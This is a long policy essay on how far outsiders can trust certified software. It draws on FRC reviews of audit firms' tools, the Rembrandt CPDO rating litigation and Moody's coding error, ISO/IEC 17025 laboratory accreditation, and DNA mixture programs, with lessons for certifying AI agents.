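Only two of the six firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates. The others said they would tell auditors about limitations through training and guidance. Firms usually prepare formal training only for tools they expect many teams to use, so this could work well for popular tools but less well for others. Suppose the central team discovers that the invoice tool mishandles returned goods. If the warning appears only in a guidance note, the auditor of a clothing wholesaler that takes back a fifth of its stock may never see it.

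Some older tools had never been formally certified because they were in use before the certification process existed. The firms said they had tested these tools at the time, but their records of the tests could be less formal. Some firms also exempted tools that only a few audit teams used. Those teams had to assess the tools themselves, and some of the assessment forms left it unclear whether teams had to complete them.

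Most firms applied the same process to every tool they certified centrally, whatever its risk. A tool that picks out suspicious sales can do more damage than one that adds up a column, so it deserves more testing. Some firms put a tool through a full UK certification, while others relied on their global network's tests and did no further testing in the UK, although their staff had typically contributed to the global tests.

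Most firms recertified a tool only after an update, and they generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when an update required recertification. Two firms had these people confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One firm required every tool to be recertified at least once every three years.

None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and one firm reported usage against targets. In 2020, the FRC had also found that firms tended to judge a tool's success by how much it was used. Their statistics often counted a tool as used once someone had opened it, even if it produced no evidence for the audit.

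Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* quotes Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, as calling AI's effect on quality "a subjective matter". She said KPMG carefully monitors the adoption of its tools and was close to its aim of having every auditor use AI on every engagement.

Jefferis has a point that a tool's effect on audit quality is difficult to measure. In 2025/26 the FRC inspected 116 audits and found that 79 per cent needed no more than limited improvements (FRC, *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, 2026). Suppose a new tool would raise that share to 84 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need inspection results for about 940 audits that used the tool and 940 that did not. At 116 inspections a year, collecting them would take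 about 16 years.

But a firm can learn something about a tool without measuring the quality of whole audits. It can check objectively whether the software finds mismatched invoices. The firm could gather misstatements discovered after past audits, run the tool on the old data, and count how many it finds.

Usage is a poor substitute because a firm can increase it by using a tool where it doesn't belong. In 2020, one of the six largest firms required its auditors to use data analytics on revenue unless they formally justified an exception, and two others encouraged it. The FRC found a few audits in which the tool did not suit the client's circumstances, and called this "perhaps an inevitable consequence of a determined push to deployment". These mistakes did not lead to a poor overall grade for any of the audits. The FRC also found that analytics had given auditors a much better understanding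 of clients' revenue, but had not led them to find and correct significant errors in it.

The 2025 review is good evidence about the firms' procedures but weak evidence about their tools. The FRC relied on the firms' answers, their documents and a small sample of tools, and didn't measure how often any tool was wrong. A firm with poor paperwork might still have an excellent invoice tool. The firms may also have closed some of the gaps since 2024.

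### Approving AI that the firm cannot inspect

In 2024 the six firms acknowledged that their certification processes might not cover the additional risks of AI, and they were planning changes. The FRC urged them to make the changes as soon as possible, because auditors were already using some AI tools. In June 2025 the FRC (2025) published its first guidance on AI in audit, which dealt mainly with documentation, covered third-party tools and introduced no new requirements.

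The FRC's second set of guidance, issued in March 2026, covers generative AI and AI agents. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. Large firms were already adopting agents for work such as analysing financial statements. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) names PwC and Deloitte among them, and reports that such firms sometimes develop the technology with companies like Nvidia.

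Even the largest firms have limited ability to inspect these tools, because they usually get the language models from someone else. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) accepts that a firm usually can't obtain a model's training data, and may not be able to examine the internal logic of other components it buys. The FRC doesn't think this rules out using them, but it expects the firm to consider the missing information when deciding how much to test. The tests may cover ordinary and unusual cases, a diverse range of clients, and situations in which the model is known to perform badly. A third party's assurance report on a component may help, but the firm may still need to test the component for its intended use.

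The FRC treats certification as approval of a tool for a particular use. A tool's success at summarising board minutes is little evidence that it can find obligations in contracts. The guidance also describes how an auditor can misuse a correct answer. A tool might correctly summarise the leases in a set of contracts, and an auditor might mistake the result for a summary of the whole contracts and miss an obligation unrelated to leases.

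Central testing is less informative when auditors write their own prompts for a model, because the firm can't test those prompts in advance as it could thoroughly test a set of 20 standard ones. The FRC suggests that a more extensive review of the output may be appropriate in such cases. Firms can also restrict auditors to a library of tested prompts, which reduces the risk but makes the tool less flexible.

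The FRC leaves the acceptable number of errors to each firm's professional judgment. That number depends on the use, since a missed paragraph matters more if nobody is going to read the original. But two firms could test the same product, find that it omits something important from 5 per cent of documents, and reach opposite decisions about whether to use it. A client would have no way of knowing which decision its own firm had made.

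Firms can accept an imperfect tool if a person reviews its work. If the tool makes an important error in a share *d* of documents, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, then

share of documents with an uncaught error = *d* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a summarising tool makes an important error in 4 per cent of documents and reviewers catch three-quarters of those errors, leaving uncaught errors in 1 per cent of documents. The vendor then improves the tool so that it errs in only 2 per cent. Reviewers now rarely see a mistake, start to skim, and catch only 40 per cent of the errors. Uncaught errors remain in 1.2 per cent of documents, slightly more than before the improvement.

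Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The FRC wants firms to train auditors to resist it, and suggests reviewers may need to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's. In one FRC example, an imaginary firm has a tool that summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The firm considers building a more complex system that might make this unnecessary, but decides it can't be confident the output would always be good enough.

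With this safeguard, the tool doesn't save the auditor the time it takes to read the minutes. It may still point the auditor to the right page or reveal a pattern across several meetings. A firm that wants to save time will be tempted to shorten the review, but it needs good evidence of the tool's error rate first.

By July 2026, according to the FRC's annual review, some firms had begun using generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, though its inspectors had seen only limited use of it on the audits they examined in the previous year. AI that scores transactions for risk or automatically matches evidence was increasingly common. The FRC also plans to review how the largest firms control generative AI.

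### Do auditors believe what the software tells them?

Auditors can misuse an approved tool by trusting it too much or too little. The best-known experiment on this question, *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), found too little trust. Auditors received evidence that contradicted management's figure for a complex estimate. Some were told that the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others that it came from a human specialist. The AI group proposed smaller adjustments to management's figure, especially when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

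Psychologists call this tendency algorithm aversion. An auditor's attitude to a source could alter a company's accounts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank expects to lose $40 million on its loans, and the contradictory evidence suggests $52 million. An auditor who gives that evidence three-quarters of the weight will propose an adjustment of $9 million, while one who gives it half the weight will propose $6 million.

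The comparison shows that the source made a difference, because the evidence was the same in both groups. It can't show how much weight an auditor should give a real AI system, because that depends on the system's accuracy.

Suppose that management's estimate is typically wrong by an amount *M* and the tool's by an amount *T*. If neither tends to err in one direction, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the tool is

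weight = *M*² / (*M*² + *T*²).

If management is typically wrong by $6 million and the tool by $3 million, the tool should get 36 / (36 + 9), or 80 per cent, of the weight, and the auditor should propose an adjustment of $9.6 million. If the tool is typically wrong by $12 million, it should get only 36 / (36 + 144), or 20 per cent, and the adjustment should be $2.4 million. An auditor who splits the difference and proposes $6 million gives the tool too little weight in the first case and too much in the second.

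Management may have a reason to prefer a low estimate of its losses, which would justify giving the tool more weight than the formula gives it. But the auditor still needs to know how accurate the tool is. Auditors fail to assess their tools both when they reject every unwelcome result from a good one and when they accept every result from a bad one. None of the six firms the FRC studied was formally tracking how its tools affected audit quality, so their auditors may have had little evidence for judging them.

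The auditors in the experiment may also have had a sensible reason to prefer the specialist. The standards require an auditor to check a specialist's competence and objectivity, and the auditor can ask the specialist to defend the figure. If auditors know that the specialist was vetted but don't know how the AI was vetted, some extra caution about the AI is reasonable, though it may not justify the size of the difference.

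Auditors don't simply defer to specialists either. Griffith (2020) interviewed auditors and valuation specialists about their work together on fair values, which are estimates of what assets would sell for. The interviews suggested that the two groups struggled over professional territory, and that auditors kept control of the audit and could make a specialist's work fit the view they already held. Auditors may therefore be undervaluing specialists as well as machines, which makes their reliance on specialists a doubtful benchmark for how much they should rely on machines.

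### Good news and bad news

The experiment did not test the situation that matters most for certification, in which a tool reports no problems. Its auditors instead received evidence that contradicted the client. An auditor who accepts such evidence has to argue with the client, and has a convenient reason to doubt it. When a tool reports no problems, the auditor can accept the result and sign without a dispute.

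The same auditor could therefore distrust software when it finds a fault and trust it when it doesn't. Suppose the invoice tool flags 300 sales at one client, and the auditor accepts the client's excuses for most of them. At another client it flags none, and the auditor concludes that the sales are genuine. Studied alone, the first audit would look like algorithm aversion and the second like automation bias, but in both the auditor has done what the client would like. To separate distrust of software from a wish to avoid arguments with clients, an experiment would need to vary both the source of the evidence and whether it supports the client.

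There are other reasons the result may not apply to ordinary audits. In an experiment, one person makes a decision about an invented company, with no manager reviewing it and no contact with a client. On a real audit, the firm may dictate how to use a tool, so the auditor's attitude to AI may hardly matter. Attitudes may also have changed since 2022. Auditors who now use AI on almost every engagement could trust it more, or they could have seen enough mistakes to trust it less.

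Inspections provide some indirect evidence about real audits. The FRC's 2026 review lists common root causes of poor audit work: auditors relied too much on the previous year's work, assumed that they already knew the business, and involved senior reviewers too late. Excessive trust in software is not on the list. Perhaps it is still rare, or perhaps firms that don't track the effects of their tools have trouble recognising it. Some firms are worried enough that they now try to hire curious people who will question automated results.

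Firms already have better evidence in their own files. For each audit that used the invoice tool, a firm could record how many of the listed sales the team investigated, how many it dismissed on the client's word, and how many unlisted sales it examined anyway. If 400 teams used the tool and none examined an unlisted sale, the firm would know that its auditors relied completely on the tool for those sales, regardless of what they might say about AI in an experiment. It could then compare that reliance with the number of errors the tool is known to miss.

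## What did reliance on credit-rating models show?

An accounting firm can study its tools in its own files, but an investor who relies on a bond's credit rating usually sees only the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors bought complicated debt because of ratings produced by models. Courts and regulators have since examined a few of those models closely enough to show where the numbers came from.

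A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a bond is to pay what it owes. On the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the highest grade and the BBB range is the lowest that counts as investment grade. Analysts rate an ordinary company by studying its accounts and prospects, but they depend heavily on a simulation to rate a bond built from hundreds of loans or contracts.

### How a model produces a grade

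In an invented example, a bank pools 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and sells a note that pays in full unless more than 15 default. If the loans default independently, the note fails about once in 27,000 simulations.

Now suppose the loans all depend on the same economy. Nine times in ten the economy is healthy, and each loan has a 3 per cent chance of default. One time in ten there is a recession, and the chance rises to 23 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the note now fails nearly one time in ten. If an agency gives its top grade to notes that fail in fewer than 1 per cent of simulations, whether this note gets that grade depends on what the agency assumes about correlation, the tendency of loans to default together. When a note's value depends on market prices, the agency also has to assume a volatility, which is how widely those prices swing.

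Investors and regulators then wrote the grades into their rules. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American states coordinate insurance regulation, sorts insurers' investments into six risk classes. According to the NAIC's *Structured Securities Project*, regulators used to take the class of every rated security directly from its rating, and the class determined how much capital the insurer needed. Many investors also had policies against holding anything below a certain grade. These rules were practical, since a state examiner can't analyse 20,000 mortgage bonds, but they meant that one wrong assumption at an agency could leave many insurers short of capital at the same time.

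### The Rembrandt notes

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO invented the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) in 2006. Thirteen Australian councils later sued over a version called the Rembrandt notes. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jagot accepted the description "grotesquely complicated" and traced how the notes got their AAA rating.

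People who bought the notes were in effect selling insurance against defaults by the companies on two market indices. They collected premiums, known as spreads, and lost money if the market spread rose after they had sold. The notes multiplied the investors' exposure by up to 15. At the maximum, a council that invested $100 was insuring $1,500 of debt, and a net loss of 6 per cent on that debt would cost it $90. The notes were designed to increase the exposure after losses, up to that limit, a strategy ABN AMRO itself compared to doubling one's bets in a casino. Within ten years the investors would either make enough to stop betting or lose about 90 per cent of their money.

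S&P rated such products by simulating their performance, generally 100,000 times. For a AAA rating, the notes had to default in less than 0.728 per cent of the simulations. ABN AMRO knew this from S&P's ratings of its earlier products and from two former S&P employees it had hired. It ran the simulations itself, found a set of assumptions that produced a AAA rating, and pressed S&P to adopt them.

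The two assumptions below mattered most in the dispute.

| | Volatility of spreads | Long-run average spread |
|---|---|---|
| S&P's starting position | 35% | 0.72% |
| ABN AMRO's proposal | 25% | 1.00% |
| S&P's final choice | 15% | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% for nine |
| Actual average since the indices began | about 28% | a little over 0.5% |

The notes would not have qualified for a AAA rating if either of S&P's starting figures had been used with ABN AMRO's other assumptions. ABN AMRO then told S&P in five written messages that the actual volatility had averaged 15 per cent. Jagot could not establish where that figure came from. S&P believed it without calculating the volatility itself, although it could easily have done so.

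S&P's rating committee thought ABN AMRO's proposed average spread of 1.00 per cent was too high, because current spreads were around 0.40 per cent or less, so it decided to model lower spreads. It combined these with a volatility of 15 per cent, believing that this described the real market. That volatility figure was even more favourable than the 25 per cent the bank had proposed.

A volatility of 15 per cent implies that a spread of 0.36 per cent typically moves by roughly 0.05 percentage points in a year, while a volatility of 28 per cent implies a move of roughly 0.10. On five-year insurance multiplied by 15, an unfavourable move of that size costs the investor about 4 per cent of the original stake at the lower volatility and 7.5 per cent at the higher, before any income or recovery. Jagot found that without the error about volatility, S&P could not have given a AAA rating on any rational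 or reasonable basis.

S&P also assumed that spreads would stay at 0.40 per cent for one year. If it had assumed two years, the notes would not have qualified for a AAA rating. Jagot called the choice of one year arbitrary and irrational, because the only reason for it was that it let the notes pass. The notes also did better in the simulations when average spreads were higher, even though higher spreads indicate greater risk. One explanation is that the model did not link spreads to defaults. S&P had adapted the model from one ABN AMRO built for an earlier product, so the bank supplied part of the method as well as some of the inputs.

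S&P had more reason for doubt by the time it rated the notes that the councils bought. In October 2006 its staff decided that the volatility assumption had to rise from 15 to 25 per cent, and realised that falling spreads were hurting these products. S&P nevertheless gave the notes a AAA on 31 October without running the model, because it treated them as a copy of an earlier issue. The notes would have failed to get a AAA if S&P had run the model with either the higher volatility or that day's actual spread of 0.294 per cent. A senior S&P analyst involved in rating the CPDO wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model".

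Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm that councils in New South Wales had dealt with for years, bought A$45 million of the notes and sold about A$16 million of them to the 13 councils. Spreads rose in the financial crisis and stayed high. By the time S&P cut the rating to BBB+ in February 2008, the notes had lost more than 60 per cent of their value. LGFS's policy did not allow it to keep notes with that rating, so it sold its remaining holding to its parent company at a loss of nearly A$16 million. The councils kept theirs until October and got back less than 10 per cent of what they invested.

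### What the courts expected of S&P

The councils relied on S&P, which relied on the bank whose product it was rating. Jagot asked what a reasonably competent rating agency would have done. Such an agency had to model the notes under conditions it could reasonably expect and under exceptional but plausible ones. Agencies could disagree about where those ranges ended, but S&P had to work out the actual volatility for itself, and its figure of 15 per cent fell outside both ranges. S&P was therefore liable for how it formed its opinion in 2006. An agency that had done the work properly could have given notes a high rating without being negligent, even if they later failed.

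S&P and the other defendants appealed. S&P now accepted that the rating was flawed but denied that it owed investors a duty of care. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) reports S&P's argument that such a duty would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees". The three appeal judges disagreed. ABN AMRO had engaged S&P to produce a rating that the bank could pass to investors, S&P knew that investors were likely to rely on it, and investors could not repeat the analysis themselves. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains that the duty covered only S&P's opinion of the credit risk, not whether the notes suited a council.

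Both courts refused to blame the councils for their own losses. Council officers "could never have asked the right questions", according to the appeal judgment quoted in Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*.

Jagot made S&P, ABN AMRO and LGFS each responsible for a third of the councils' losses. S&P and ABN AMRO also had to split LGFS's own loss equally. LGFS owed its third because it had misdescribed the notes to the councils, failed to disclose a conflict of interest and sold a product that its licence did not cover. On appeal, the judges kept the equal shares for the negligence claim. But according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest*, they limited the splitting of statutory damages to claims about one kind of misleading conduct. InvestorDaily's *Federal Court rejects S&P appeal* (2014) reported that all three companies were 100 per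 cent liable, which would let a council seek its whole loss from whichever of them could pay.

Clarke and Edwards object that the judges never asked whether it was reasonable for investors to rely on the rating alone. An investor who can't assess a product could hire an adviser or buy something simpler, and a right to sue the agency may discourage both. European law is stricter, letting investors sue only over intentional or grossly negligent breaches of its rules, and only if they relied on the rating reasonably. In *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, CMS expects sophisticated investors, or buyers of simpler products, to have much more trouble establishing a duty of care.

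The objection is fairly persuasive for LGFS, whose business was selling investments. It is weaker for the councils, because they did take advice from LGFS. In the refund example, the retailer is in the councils' position. The auditor is closer to S&P, because it sells an opinion and can demand evidence before giving it. An auditor who repeats a vendor's claim that its judge model catches 80 per cent of failures, without checking any transcripts, makes much the same mistake as S&P. But S&P could have calculated the volatility from market data, and it is less clear what a court would expect of an auditor whose vendor refuses to release the transcripts.

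### An error that outsiders couldn't see

S&P's assumptions were debatable, but an investigation by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), found that S&P's competitor Moody's had made a programming error in rating similar products.

Moody's built a new model for constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs) in 2006 and used it to rate notes from 12 issuers. In January 2007, an analyst investigating why an investment bank's model gave different results found an error in Moody's code. The error had raised the model's results for 11 of the issuers by 1.5 to 3.5 notches (steps on the rating scale). The affected notes had a combined face value of just under $1 billion.

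Moody's corrected the code in February but did not change the ratings. One member of the rating committee wrote that they would rather adjust other assumptions than "allow for the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against downgrades, partly to protect Moody's reputation. Moody's began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions, and still did not mention the error. The public learned of the error from the Financial Times in May 2008. Moody's then held an investigation and dismissed three managers. The SEC brought no fraud case because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over a committee that had met in Europe.

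That summer Moody's found another coding error, this time in the model it used to monitor CPDOs after rating them. It put €854 million of notes under review, according to *CPDOs under review as Moody's announces further error*.

An investor could have read everything Moody's published about its method without finding the first error, because the fault was in the code. The analyst found it only because a second model gave a different answer. Comparing models would have been less useful for the Rembrandt notes. S&P had adapted its model from ABN AMRO's, so the two could share a fault and give the same wrong answer. Two AI testing tools have the same problem if they use the same language model as a judge.

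AI certification could see a delay like the 11 months between the corrected code and the first downgrades, because a vendor can repair its judge model overnight and leave last month's certificates unchanged. A certification scheme could require vendors to report scoring errors to auditors and rescore the affected agents, which takes little work if the vendor has kept the transcripts.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

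After the crisis, governments tried to reduce dependence on ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and replace them with standards of creditworthiness that the agencies considered appropriate. In principles published the same year, the Financial Stability Board asked authorities elsewhere to remove such references where possible, and expected banks and investors to make their own credit assessments instead of following ratings mechanically.

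Removing credit ratings from a rule doesn't make institutions able to assess mortgage bonds themselves. A large bank can hire analysts, but a smaller institution may buy another company's model instead. American insurance regulators also did this, starting before Congress passed Section 939A, which did not bind them because states regulate insurance.

Rating agencies had downgraded to below investment grade nearly 70 per cent of the mortgage securities they had originally rated AAA. Under the existing rules, the capital that life insurers needed for such securities would have risen from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion. Insurers complained that the agencies were undervaluing their holdings. In November 2009, the NAIC chose the investment manager PIMCO to reassess securities backed by home loans (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). A year later BlackRock, another investment manager, began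 doing the same for commercial mortgages. The regulators helped to set the economic scenarios, but the calculations used the vendors' proprietary models.

PIMCO and BlackRock estimated the share of each security's principal that its holder should expect to lose. In *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, Becker and Opp (2013) found that these estimates contained some information that neither ratings nor market prices did, but predicted defaults no better than ratings did. By 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system.

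Most of the harm seems to have come from the new formula. Roughly, an insurer's required capital became

capital = value in the insurer's books − (face value − expected loss).

In Becker and Opp's example, a $100 bond has a 5 per cent chance of paying nothing, so its expected loss is $5. An insurer that carries the bond at $100 needs $5 of capital, while one that carries it at $95 needs practically none, although it still has a 5 per cent chance of losing all $95. Even perfect estimates from PIMCO and BlackRock would not have fixed this, because the capital formula does not cover losses larger than the expected loss.

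Insurers responded by taking more risk. The investment-grade share of the newly issued commercial mortgage securities they bought fell from 92.5 per cent in the two years before the change to 47 per cent in the two years after it. Over the same period, the investment-grade share of their corporate bond purchases, which the new rules did not affect, fell only from 91.3 to 89.1 per cent. A general appetite for risk therefore does not easily explain the shift.

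The reform dealt with the conflict of interest over payment. Issuers pay for most credit ratings, but the regulator paid PIMCO and BlackRock, so the vendors had no reason to please a bond's issuer. Both firms also invest in such securities, but Becker and Opp found no sign that either had used its new position to help its own trading. However, the regulators still depended on models they did not own.

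### Regulators return to the ratings

Insurers kept using ratings for most other investments, and in recent years the NAIC has become worried about those too. Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are now privately placed, meaning the issuer sells them directly to a few investors (Rosanes, 2026, *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*). These bonds may carry private ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors see, so outsiders can't compare a rating with anyone else's view or count how many of an agency's private ratings turn out badly.

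In August 2024 an NAIC committee adopted a procedure for setting aside a rating that its staff find too optimistic (Kramer Levin, *NAIC committee adopts new procedures allowing discretion on rated securities*). ThinkAdvisor's *This new definition could hurt some annuity issuers safety scores* (2025) reported a prediction that the NAIC would use this power sparingly. By September 2026 the regulators were planning further checks on the ratings and valuations of $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*).

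The NAIC also wants to examine the agencies themselves. With PwC as its consultant, it has drafted a framework for deciding which agencies' ratings insurers may use to calculate capital. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) describes about 90 pages of objections and comments. Fitch wants regulators to judge agencies by how often the bonds they rated later defaulted. KBRA, a smaller agency, says that a difference between two agencies' ratings isn't evidence of weak analysis. S&P warns that penalising differences would encourage "herd behavior".

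S&P has a good point, which also applies to AI testing tools. If a certification scheme penalized every vendor whose results differed from the others', vendors would copy one another's prompts, and auditors would lose a second opinion. But Moody's found its error by investigating a difference. A regulator can ask two agencies to explain why they disagree without telling either to change its rating.

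### How far AI audits resemble ratings

ABN AMRO hired S&P to rate its product and kept pressing S&P to use the assumptions it wanted. An AI developer likewise chooses and pays its auditor, and AIUC's combined roles create further conflicts of interest. The insurance reform suggests that changing who pays is worthwhile, but a buyer would still need separate evidence that the test works.

The Rembrandt case also complicates the argument for keeping tests secret. At least one person at S&P thought that ABN AMRO had effectively "gamed" the model, whether or not it meant to, which is what secret tests are supposed to prevent. But ABN AMRO had learned how S&P's model worked from earlier deals and former employees, while the councils knew only the grade. Keeping a test secret is worse than disclosing it if the company being tested can find out how it works but the people who might check the result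 can't. Before accepting a vendor's case for secrecy, an auditor should find out whether developers can buy practice runs or hire the people who wrote the test prompts.

Regulators so far rely much less on AI test results than they did on credit ratings. New York requires bias audits of hiring tools but sets no pass mark, and no capital rule depends on an agent's score. If governments or insurers begin to require a particular certificate, an error in one vendor's judge model could affect every certified product, much as the downgrades of mortgage securities affected many insurers at once.

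The comparison is limited because a rating forecasts defaults, which people can later count. If an agency gives 1,000 notes a default probability of 0.728 per cent over ten years, about seven should default. If 40 do, something is probably wrong with the ratings, though a single recession can cause many defaults at once, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. A certificate for the refund agent contains no forecast that definite, and many of the agent's failures may never be discovered.

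Even in credit, a rating agency's track record helps only with products that have existed long enough to test its ratings. CPDOs had existed for only a few months in 2006, so S&P's long experience with corporate bonds was little evidence of how well it could rate them. Members of the NAIC's working group acknowledge the same difficulty with private credit. Most AI agents are also too new, but a tester's results are easier to check than a credit forecast. S&P could not rerun ten years of credit markets to see whether its forecast was right, whereas a tester can send the refund agent another 1,000 prompts tomorrow and have people check the judge model's labels by hand.

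## What does laboratory accreditation check about software?

A tester who sends the refund agent another 1,000 prompts is doing laboratory work. Laboratories show that they are competent through accreditation, in which an accreditation body assesses them against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The standard applies to laboratories of any size and covers the software they buy.

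### How a laboratory earns accreditation

A laboratory applies for accreditation for particular tests, such as measuring lead in drinking water, so accreditation is more specific than certification of a management system. The accreditation body sends assessors, including someone who understands the tests. They read the laboratory's procedures, watch its staff at work, and trace some finished reports back through the records. The laboratory must correct any failings before it is accredited, and assessors return at least every two years.

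Much of an accreditation assessment concerns documents. IECEx, an international scheme for certifying equipment used in explosive atmospheres, has a checklist that goes through ISO/IEC 17025 one requirement at a time. Each line has a space for "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and another for the laboratory document that supports the answer. A good assessor will go further, but it is easier to confirm that a laboratory has a procedure for choosing software than to find out whether the choice was a good one.

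Suppose a laboratory wants accreditation for testing whether AI agents grant improper refunds, and buys a vendor's tool to run the tests. Several clauses of the standard apply to that purchase.

Clause 6.4 treats software as equipment. The laboratory must check that the tool meets its requirements before using it, and record the version. If the tool gives doubtful results, the laboratory must stop using it and work out which earlier results the fault may have affected. A laboratory that repaired its code but left its earlier results alone, as Moody's did with its ratings, would break this rule.

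Clause 6.6 covers outside products and services. The laboratory sets criteria for choosing suppliers, monitors those suppliers, and makes sure that what it buys meets its needs. An assessor could ask why the laboratory picked a particular vendor. But if the laboratory's criteria are price, data security and quick support, a vendor can meet all of them without measuring how many failures its judge model misses.

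Clause 7.2, on methods, offers the most protection. A laboratory that uses an established standard method only has to show that it can perform the method properly. A laboratory has to validate any method that is non-standard, developed in-house, or used outside its intended scope. It can do this by testing items with known answers, varying the conditions to see whether the results hold, or comparing the method with another one. There is no long-established standard method for testing refund agents, so the laboratory should expect to do some validation. For example, it might label 500 replies by hand and count how many the judge gets wrong.

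Clause 7.6 also requires the laboratory to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. Repeating the test shows how much the results vary but not how many failures the judge misses every time, so the uncertainty estimate is useful only if it includes the judge's errors.

Clause 7.7 requires the laboratory to keep checking its results once the method is in use. It can retest old items, include blind samples, or take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same items to several laboratories and compares their results.

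Finally, clause 7.11 covers the systems that collect, process, store and report data. The laboratory must validate them before use, and must authorise, document and validate any changes. A note to this clause relaxes the validation requirement for purchased software.

### Software in general use

Under the note, a laboratory can regard commercial software "in general use within its designed application range" as sufficiently validated. An older version, which In Compliance's *Software Validation Relative to EMC Lab Assessments* reproduces, gave word processors, databases and statistical programs as examples, which the current edition omits.

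The note is sensible for a spreadsheet. If a popular spreadsheet added up columns wrongly, its users would soon notice, because many of them can check a sum. Making every laboratory check its arithmetic again would waste money. But popularity is evidence of accuracy only when users would notice a mistake. Five hundred companies could use the same judge model for a year without discovering that it misses 60 per cent of improper refunds, because they look at the replies it flags and seldom read the rest.

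The note is guidance, and it doesn't excuse the laboratory from validating its methods under clause 7.2. A strict assessor could insist on seeing a popular judge model's error rates, while a lenient one could accept the tool because it is commercial and widely used. Vendors would prefer the lenient reading. Datamine, which sells data systems to mining laboratories, writes that the standard lets laboratories consider such software "inherently validated", a stronger term than the note's "sufficiently", but adds that they must validate their own configuration.

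Even a careful laboratory may learn little about the vendor's work on a tool, because the standard doesn't require anyone to inspect the vendor's code or the evidence behind its claims. The vendor also states the range its product is designed for, which can be as broad as "AI agents". Wide use of one version is weak evidence about a newly released one.

### DNA mixtures as a test case

Forensic laboratories already use commercial software to interpret DNA mixtures, and the results are about as hard to check as a judge model's labels. A swab from a door handle, for example, may contain DNA from three people, in quantities so small that parts of each person's profile are missing. Analysts used to interpret such mixtures with simpler statistics. *First impressions matter*, an article on forensic reporting tools, describes one criticism of those methods, that they could be biased if the analyst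 settled on one interpretation before estimating how rare the DNA was. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele instead weigh many possible combinations of contributors. *When algorithms testify* points out that the analyst still makes important decisions, including how to present the result in court.

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if a particular person contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the particular person contributed, and a ratio of 1/1,000 means they are 1,000 times more probable if an unrelated person did.

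### One drug package and two programs

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) compares results from a California drug case in which laboratories ran STRmix and TrueAllele on DNA from the same package. STRmix calculated that the data were 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. Both results favoured the defendant, but they differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

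A gap that wide could matter to a jury. Suppose a juror starts out thinking the odds are ten to one that the DNA is the defendant's. The STRmix result should lower the probability to about 29 per cent, so the juror could still reasonably suspect the defendant. The lowest TrueAllele result should lower it to less than 1 in 100,000.

Thompson examined the results at each tested location on the DNA and found several reasons why the two programs' results differed. The laboratory equipment draws a peak for each DNA fragment it detects, and a very low peak may be real DNA or noise. The analyst using STRmix ignored peaks lower than 40 units, while TrueAllele models the noise and can use much lower peaks. The programs also differed in their modelling parameters and methods, and in the share of the DNA they attributed to each contributor. Thompson also found that TrueAllele used an ad hoc procedure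 to assign its ratios at some locations.

The developers of both programs replied. Perlin, a co-founder of the company behind TrueAllele, blames the threshold. Perlin, Butt and Wilson report in their *Commentary on* Thompson's paper (2024) that TrueAllele used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. They then reran STRmix with other thresholds.

| Program | Threshold (units) | Peaks used | Ratio in favour of the defendant |
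|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix | 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix | 40 (used in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix | 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix | 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele | none | 210 | 1.2 million |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data yielded more information. The figures broadly support this, although going from 38 peaks to 54 weakened the STRmix result about sixfold. They also reject the term "ad hoc", saying that TrueAllele's lower limit on its ratios came from a validation study. Their explanation accounts for most of the difference between the programs' results, but it also means that one setting can change the same program's answer more than a million-fold.

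Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, replying from the STRmix side in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), agree that the programs had different inputs. With a threshold of 25, their STRmix result was about 125,000 in the defendant's favour, within a factor of about 13 of the TrueAllele figure they used. They don't take this as a reason to lower the threshold, since doing so added 11 peaks, some of which may have been noise.

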